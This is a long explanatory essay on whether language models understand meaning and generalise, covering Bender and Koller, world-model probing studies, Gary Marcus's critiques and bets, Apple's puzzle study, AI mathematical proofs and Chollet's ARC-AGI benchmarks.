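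Later work found that the representation was simpler than it first appeared. Li and colleagues could not read the board with a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the network's activity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, could do so once they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven kinds of model trained on the game, including Llama-2 and Mistral, and presents its results as more direct evidence for an internal board. Models trained on ordinary text contain comparable structures. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes work showing that Llama-2 represents places and dates in a way that linear probes can read.

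These results are strong evidence against the idea that a predictor must either grasp meaning in Bender and Koller's sense or memorise endless replies. The network did neither, but it reconstructed a hidden state from sequences of tokens and used that state in new positions, although nobody had built in the ability to do so.

The Othello results are weaker evidence about meaning itself. Othello is a small, closed world in which the rules and the moves so far determine the state of the board, and much of what people talk about is not so fully determined. The researchers also supplied the link between the network's activity and the actual board, by training their probe on the true positions. Bender and Koller said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of physical objects, and the Othello network could not pick out a disc either.

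### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked the more ambitious question of whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn a general law that explains them. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to much else.

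They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it already represented the things that determine the force, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers used software to find the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple method that had access to the true state of each system.

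Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, so it seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as its original task required. They describe such shortcuts as heuristics that fail to carry over to new tasks. But in their own results, learning to predict moves did help with new tasks. A transformer asked which colour had more discs was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first trained on games and 75.4 per cent if it had not.

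In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure on orbits to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as an unrelated token, so it had to learn that neighbouring positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and their network learned ellipses. When they limited its input to the two most recent positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly.

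This defends transformers in general, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew that two are enough to determine the next in Newton's physics. When the network had a long history, it fitted ellipses instead and predicted orbits better, so training for accurate prediction can favour the shallower theory.

Building a representation is also different from using it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) makes this distinction and finds that a few worked examples in the prompt can get a model to use its representation. That would explain how the Othello network could contain a board that probes can read and still use it poorly elsewhere. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also says that models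 represent games and geography, but cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models failed to track changes over many steps.

Vafa and colleagues ran one small test on three commercial models, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, then asked for the numbers at the other 440 without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although any of these models could have recited Newton's law of gravitation. This fits the suspicion that a model can write fluently about physics and still fail to apply it. But a physicist might also struggle with unlabelled numbers, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

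### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller allowed that a machine could conceivably learn meaning if its data included something beyond form, such as photographs or signs of whether a conversation had succeeded. They thought that language models might well become components of such a system.

Leading companies now build systems of roughly this kind. Their models train on images as well as text. Coding agents run programs and read the results, which the Java learner could not do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, gives models feedback on what they do. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) argues that such rewards are a meaningful kind of grounding, and notes that xAI used half of Grok 4's training computation for reinforcement learning. The post also agrees with Bender and Koller that models remain less grounded than people in fundamental ways.

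How much images help is uncertain. *Using perspectival words is harder than vocabulary words for humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models trained on both images and text. People found perspectival words, whose use depends on someone's point of view, harder than ordinary vocabulary, and the models had even more trouble with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images are enough in principle, because a model that learns which captions go with which pictures may only have learned another set of correlations.

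Some evidence also suggests that text carries more information about the visible world than the octopus story implies. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that researchers can map language models' representations of words onto vision models' representations of images closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from a word. Bender and Koller imagined a learner given text and unlabelled photos, and thought it had no way to connect them. It may have a way if the text and photos have similar internal structure. But researchers generally fit these mappings using some known pairs of words and pictures, which the imagined learner doesn't have.

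### What counts as meaning

The conclusion also depends on the first premise. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. On one rival view, a word's meaning is its role within a system of concepts. Knowing what "widow" means is knowing how it relates to marriage, death and spouses, and nobody learns what "prime number" means just by being shown one. Text contains much information about these relations, so a text predictor could learn such meanings. Steven Piantadosi, who argued that language models refute Chomsky, takes a similar view.

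Bender and Koller anticipated this and replied that relations among words or internal representations are a deeper kind of syntax, and that calling them meaning ignores that language is for conveying intentions to other people. This is a reasonable objection to a theory that leaves out reference altogether, since knowing how "coconut" relates to "palm" and "milk" would not tell anyone which object on the beach is the coconut.

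Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters but argue that some language models achieve it. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and treat reference as the important one here. On the theories they draw on, an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and the system's history has given it the function of carrying that information. Text can carry the information because people who have seen coconuts write about them. Training on human feedback can supply the function because people reward true answers. They conclude that a model needs neither images nor a body to refer to things, but they decline to say whether it understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

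Bender and Koller write in their answer that neural representations cannot be communicative intents because they are insufficient to "correctly build a coconut catapult". This remark is the important part of their answer for predictions about AGI because it makes meaning depend partly on performance. A system that supplied a good design for a new device would therefore count against their argument.

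Bender and Koller could instead say that designing a catapult never required meaning. They considered a similar response in 2020, when programs were starting to learn translation without seeing any translated texts. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as conventional ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who responds to every success by saying that the task did not require understanding can keep the claim about meaning, but must give up the predicted failures. The argument then becomes Searle's, and sets no limit on what a machine can do.

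## Marcus on generalisation and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues that neural networks, including language models, do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on cases that don't. Researchers call the ability to handle unfamiliar cases out-of-distribution generalisation. Marcus has been writing about this problem since 1998, and he also founded a machine learning company, which Uber bought.

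### Rules and variables

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that a mind needs something like the variables of algebra. An English speaker who hears the invented verb "to blick" knows that its past tense is "blicked". The rule "add -ed to the verb" has a slot that any verb can fill, even an unfamiliar one.

His simplest example of a network without such slots used the task of repeating the input. He trained networks on binary numbers that all ended in 0, so that 1010 gave 1010 and 0100 gave 0100. The networks generalised well to other even numbers, but when he tested them on 1111, they answered 1110. People who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111. A network of this kind has a separate output unit for each digit, and training adjusts each unit's connections separately. The last unit had only been trained to stay off, and what the other three had learned about copying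 did not carry over to it.

Babies seem able to generalise a pattern to new sounds. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". Afterwards the babies paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern ("wo fe fe") than in the same one ("wo fe wo"). Because all the test syllables were new, Marcus concluded that the babies had learned a rule with variables.

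The binary-number example was a fair criticism of the networks of its day, but transformers are different. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it, almost regardless of what the words are. That is close to a variable, and the network learned it through ordinary training. Marcus had always allowed that some network could implement variables, since the brain presumably does. But if training can produce them, his argument no longer shows that engineers must build them in.

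### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a commentary for Fortune, Marcus (2025) quotes the two central points of an essay he published in March 2022. The first was that the measures which improve with scale, such as accuracy in predicting words, do not measure comprehension. The second was that scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's accuracy to its size, data and computing power, are "mere observations that might not hold forever", unlike laws such as gravity.

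Leading figures in the field mocked Marcus. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, replied that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. By the end of 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said that scaling laws were not physical laws. Marcus also predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users did complain when it came out in 2025 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*).

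Buntz adds that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, praised Marcus for being the first to argue the limits of language models. Sutton's support is striking because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the standard text in favour of relying on computing power. But his support extends only to Marcus's diagnosis and not to his remedy, since "The Bitter Lesson" also warns researchers against building human knowledge into their systems, which Marcus wants them to do more.

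Marcus's claim that AI was "hitting a wall" was wrong if it meant that AI would soon stop improving, since models' time horizons have grown faster since then. The claim looks more accurate if he meant that bigger word predictors would not be enough by themselves, because developers have since added reasoning and tools. In early 2025, Marcus doubted that longer reasoning would overcome the approach's limits. He noted that every company was demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so generate vast amounts of verified training data. He thought it unlikely to work as well on open-ended real-world problems.

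METR's time horizons are much shorter when it requires 80 per cent success, which gives Marcus some support on reliability. But the 80 per cent horizon has been growing too, which is hard to explain if unreliability is a defect that more training cannot fix.

### Neurosymbolic AI

Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI as a remedy, which combines a neural network with a symbolic system. A symbolic system works with explicit rules, variables and facts, as a calculator or a database does. The network handles perception and educated guesses, and the symbolic system does the steps that must be exact.

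Marcus thinks the mind is made of parts that work in different ways. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he complained that language models only predict sequences, which is just one of the things a mind does. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. He suggested that AGI might be the wrong goal for now. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is betting on the opposite approach, a single model that companies adapt slightly for each use.

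Chatbots now routinely write programs, run them and read the results. Marcus counts this as a vindication in his July 2025 post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. His view has held up well as engineering advice, because a model gets long calculations right more often when it uses a program than when it works through them in text.

It is less clear that these hybrids support his account of what networks lack. The network determines when to write a program, writes it and interprets the output. A program is a set of rules with variables, and one that returns its input unchanged works for 1111 as well as for 1010. A model that can write correct programs for unfamiliar purposes must therefore handle rules and variables somehow, even if it is poor at applying them a thousand times in a row without error.

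### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published evidence of just this kind of slipping. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Marcus covered it in a post called *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

The researchers chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The others involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying mutually suspicious pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the last two with versions that did not reason at length.

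On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving a model the full procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

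That last finding impressed Marcus most, because the procedure is short. The puzzle has three pegs, and the player moves one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then moves the *n* − 1 onto it. The number of moves is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes one move, M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1, which is 1,023 moves for ten discs. Claude got fewer than 80 per cent of its seven-disc attempts right and almost none with eight discs. Marcus pointed out that AI programs had been solving the puzzle since 1957.

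The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as his co-author. He objected that long solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that some models had written that they were stopping for that reason. The table tests this objection. It assumes that each move takes ten tokens (words or word fragments) to write. The last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99.9 or 99 per cent of the time.

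| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Perfect at 99.9% per move | Perfect at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | almost 0 |

Apple allowed 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, that limit makes 13 discs impossible, and perhaps smaller puzzles too if the model also lists moves in its working, but it cannot explain failure at eight. Marcus made the same point in reply to the critics. The last two columns suggest a more mundane explanation. If the researchers count only perfect solutions, a model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves will seem to fail suddenly at about eight discs, even though its ability does not change at that size.

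Occasional slips don't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing that needs only 11. The Apple researchers suspected that larger river crossings were rare in the training data, which would fit Marcus's argument about generalisation.

Lawsen made a stronger objection when he pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. This invalidates the results on the largest river puzzles, but not the models' failure on the small one.

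Lawsen also reported that models easily wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. Marcus replied that such programs are all over the web, so a model could be repeating one. Lawsen later said that he had written the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes, though the point about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

Few people could write out 1,023 moves without an error either. Marcus replied that we build computers to do what people can't do reliably, and that AGI ought to combine human flexibility with a computer's precision. That is a reasonable goal for AGI, but it is a higher standard than matching people. A machine that used a program for a long calculation would also be doing what a sensible person does.

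### The exchange in Nature

In the February 2026 Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that it does. They wrote that general intelligence is a matter of breadth and depth, and does not require perfection or a humanlike mind. They noted that we call people intelligent even though no one is competent at everything. They cited results in mathematics and science, and a 2025 version of the Turing test in which judges who chatted with a person and a machine took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

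Marcus replied in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan. Their longer version is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI, which used to require coping with a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They also argue that tests are easy to game, since chatbots have passed Turing tests by exploiting gullible judges and developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests.

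They also think that behaviour alone is poor evidence of intelligence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had not seen before, and nobody concluded that pigeons could reason in general. Quattrociocchi and colleagues then describe a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

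The appeal to the original definition is hard to reconcile with the complaint about behaviour. That definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments, so it is a standard of behaviour and doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. The pigeons fall short of it because of everything else they can't do. The study of news sources is better evidence, because a system that is confident when it should be unsure will make bad decisions in unfamiliar situations.

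Quattrociocchi and colleagues were unimpressed by AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions mostly recombined known techniques, and some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed open despite many attempts.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed it the next day. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent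 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Two days later, Marcus (2026) published *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, "current AI could *not* have done it on its own". The work had also relied on Lean, which Marcus described as symbolic AI, and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people formalised over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that led to little else.

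Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, supports both sides. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude proposed one of the strangest steps in the argument, and Alpöge counted tens of comparable moments. He works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to give it generous credit, but he also credits himself with the decisive choice of direction.

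An earlier attempt supports Marcus's view. Someone had asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but found a lesser new result along the way, which Anthropic described in August.

Some of Marcus's other points were weaker. He called the proof inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages, a figure he took from Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge then admitted that the number was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Marcus had also heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge's statement describes some of its central ideas as new. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas models like Claude also write software. Lean mainly checks a proof, so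 the network still has to find it.

Credit for the proof may also be worth a million dollars. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered that sum in 2000 for a proof, and has not decided whether Alpöge should get it. Its president told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* (וייזברג, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

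A result that Anthropic published on 2 December is a better test of whether AI needs a human guide. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns linear transformations, such as those that stretch, rotate or shear a space. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether something similar holds in Hilbert spaces, the infinite-dimensional spaces that physicists use. Specifically, they wanted to know whether every bounded linear transformation maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Anthropic's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that has no such subspace.

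According to a note in the paper, described in Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal Claude model found the argument on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude on the presentation. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published an explanation for human readers.

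Marcus made his claim about guidance before this result came out, and only about the Riemann hypothesis. But a five-page construction cannot be dismissed as brute force, and the paper credits the argument to the model. This is also not the only exception. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each.

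A sceptic can still point out that somebody at Anthropic presumably chose the problem, and that a company's note about its own product is weak evidence that the product had little help. Claude also built on a construction that OpenAI had published in October for a related, easier problem, but this is a minor objection because human mathematicians build on each other's work in the same way.

Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, drew a much more alarming conclusion from a similar premise. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

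The two men disagree mainly about how many tasks have results that a computer can usefully check. The results of a contract negotiation can't be checked this way. Those of AI research partly can, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a new training method lowers the error rate, though not whether a question was worth asking. If that is enough to automate most of the research, AI could speed up its own development even if it remains unreliable at negotiating contracts for a while.

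### Predictions and bets

Marcus puts dates and money on his views more often than most critics do. He made two of his bet offers to Elon Musk, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* (Marcus). These are the main examples, apart from his warnings of an investment bubble.

| Made | Prediction or bet | Status in December 2026 |
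|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Large neural networks will state falsehoods as fact (now called hallucination) | Correct |
| 2016 | Unusual situations will be a serious obstacle for driverless cars | Correct about the difficulty |
| March 2022 | Scaling laws might not hold forever, and scale will not bring comprehension | Disputed |
| June 2022 | $500,000 against AGI by 2029 | Musk does not appear to have accepted |
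| April 2024 | $10 million against AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Musk does not appear to have accepted; Marcus would very probably have won |
| 2024 | Verifiable methods will help mathematics more than other fields | Correct so far |
| December 2024 | Bet with Miles Brundage on ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did accept. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result, and both agree that eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

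Seven of the tasks are things that competent adults or experts do, or close to it:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
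- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", each with little or no human involvement. Brundage cannot win without at least one of these three, even if AI does all seven of the more ordinary tasks.

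Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning soon after he made the bet, but that figure is nearly two years old, and the mathematical task now looks much easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's wording, Marcus and Brundage settled on a test that uses 20 papers from different areas and requires success on all of them. Litt has since conceded a separate bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

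The dispute over credit could decide the task about scientific discoveries. Alpöge's guidance would probably disqualify the Riemann proof, because the task requires "little or no human involvement". The invariant subspace result more plausibly meets that requirement, but the judges would have to decide whether a theorem in pure mathematics is a scientific discovery, and whether this one shifted a paradigm. Brundage has until the end of 2027 to find a clearer case.

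## Chollet's tests of learning new tasks

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, shares Marcus's concern with unfamiliar cases and built a definition of intelligence and a series of tests around it. While working at Google, Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games, and treated each win as a step towards general intelligence.

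### Buying skill

Chollet objects that developers can make a program skilled at any single task by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data, it would play well but hardly generalise.

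His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it and can probably learn other things. A machine, however, may have reached the same level by a method that is useless outside chess.

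Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest solution to the practice cases would have to change to work on the test cases. It is zero if that solution already works.

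In an invented example, two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.4 units of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs 2.4 units and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce a solution. No general method can compute that length, so users of the formula have to approximate it.

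Chollet's measure lowers a system's score only for prior information that is relevant to the task. If a language model trained on the whole web solves a visual puzzle, its knowledge of Roman history lowers its score very little, but training on a million similar puzzles would lower it a lot.

Chollet does not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, welcomes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet's definition also differs from definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work. A firm that needs its accounts done has no reason to care whether the model's skill came from training on large amounts of data, unless the work changes in ways the data did not cover.

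### From puzzles to games

The 2019 paper included a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with the right size and every cell correct. In one puzzle, the solver has to work out from the examples that a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle.

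The puzzles contain no words or letters. They rely only on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after. These include the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. By late 2024, the best score was 55.5 per cent. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report from the foundation that Chollet had started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, called the test's survival strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well on the test shortly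 after the 2024 competition ended.

Like the models in Apple's study, o3 was a reasoning model. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even the latest language models do poorly on the 2019 puzzles without such reasoning. Chollet was therefore right that bigger text predictors would not be enough. He had also expected a solver to need a special programming language with core knowledge built in by hand, and had called creating one critical to progress on general AI, but the reasoning models did not need one.

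ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required solvers to combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or work out what a symbol stood for. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the average person's score as 60 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers wanted to test whether a system could explore a game, build a model of how it works, figure out the goal for itself and plan its moves. They thought current models lacked these abilities, which the static puzzles had not required.

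Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz reported the two November scores on the standard setup.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% |
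| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% standard |

The games measure something that the puzzles do not. In November 2026, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

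### How large was the gap?

ARC Prize (2026) launched the games with the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it, so the 100 per cent means that every game can be solved by people, not that a typical person finishes them all.

To score a model on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person took in a good first attempt by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the human baseline is noisy and that the squaring penalises slower play for no good reason.

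The squaring exaggerated the gap, but it can't account for most of it. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4 per cent. A model that scores 0.5 per cent overall can therefore have finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by difficulty, which could include the easy opening level of every game but not much more.

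By September, the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. The notation resembles the special programming language that Chollet had wanted engineers to supply.

### Training for the test

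In 2019, Chollet wrote that a good test of intelligence should be impossible to practise for, but developers found a way to practise for his. A model can invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the foundation believes this happened with both sets of puzzles, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the right colours for the numbers in ARC's data files, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

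Chollet believes that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing". If he is right, those models deserve much less credit under the formula than their scores suggest, because that training counts as priors. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that draws the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule that it can reuse in closely related problems, which one correct grid cannot show.

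For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. This makes targeted training less useful, though a company with enough money could commission hundreds of its own games to train on. But a model that learned to explore unfamiliar games this way would have learned a more general skill than how to play Dota 2.

### Adapted setups and cost

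The same model can get very different scores depending on the software that connects it to the game. At launch, the foundation refused to give models any special help on its official leaderboard because it had seen how misleading such help could be. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but it scored 0 on another game with or without the software, because the human ingenuity that had solved the first game did not transfer to the second.

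On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra's near-perfect scores came from an adapted setup that preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Nothing in the foundation's description suggests that this gives the model hints about the games. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The adapted score is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard score is better for comparing companies, since every model uses the same setup.

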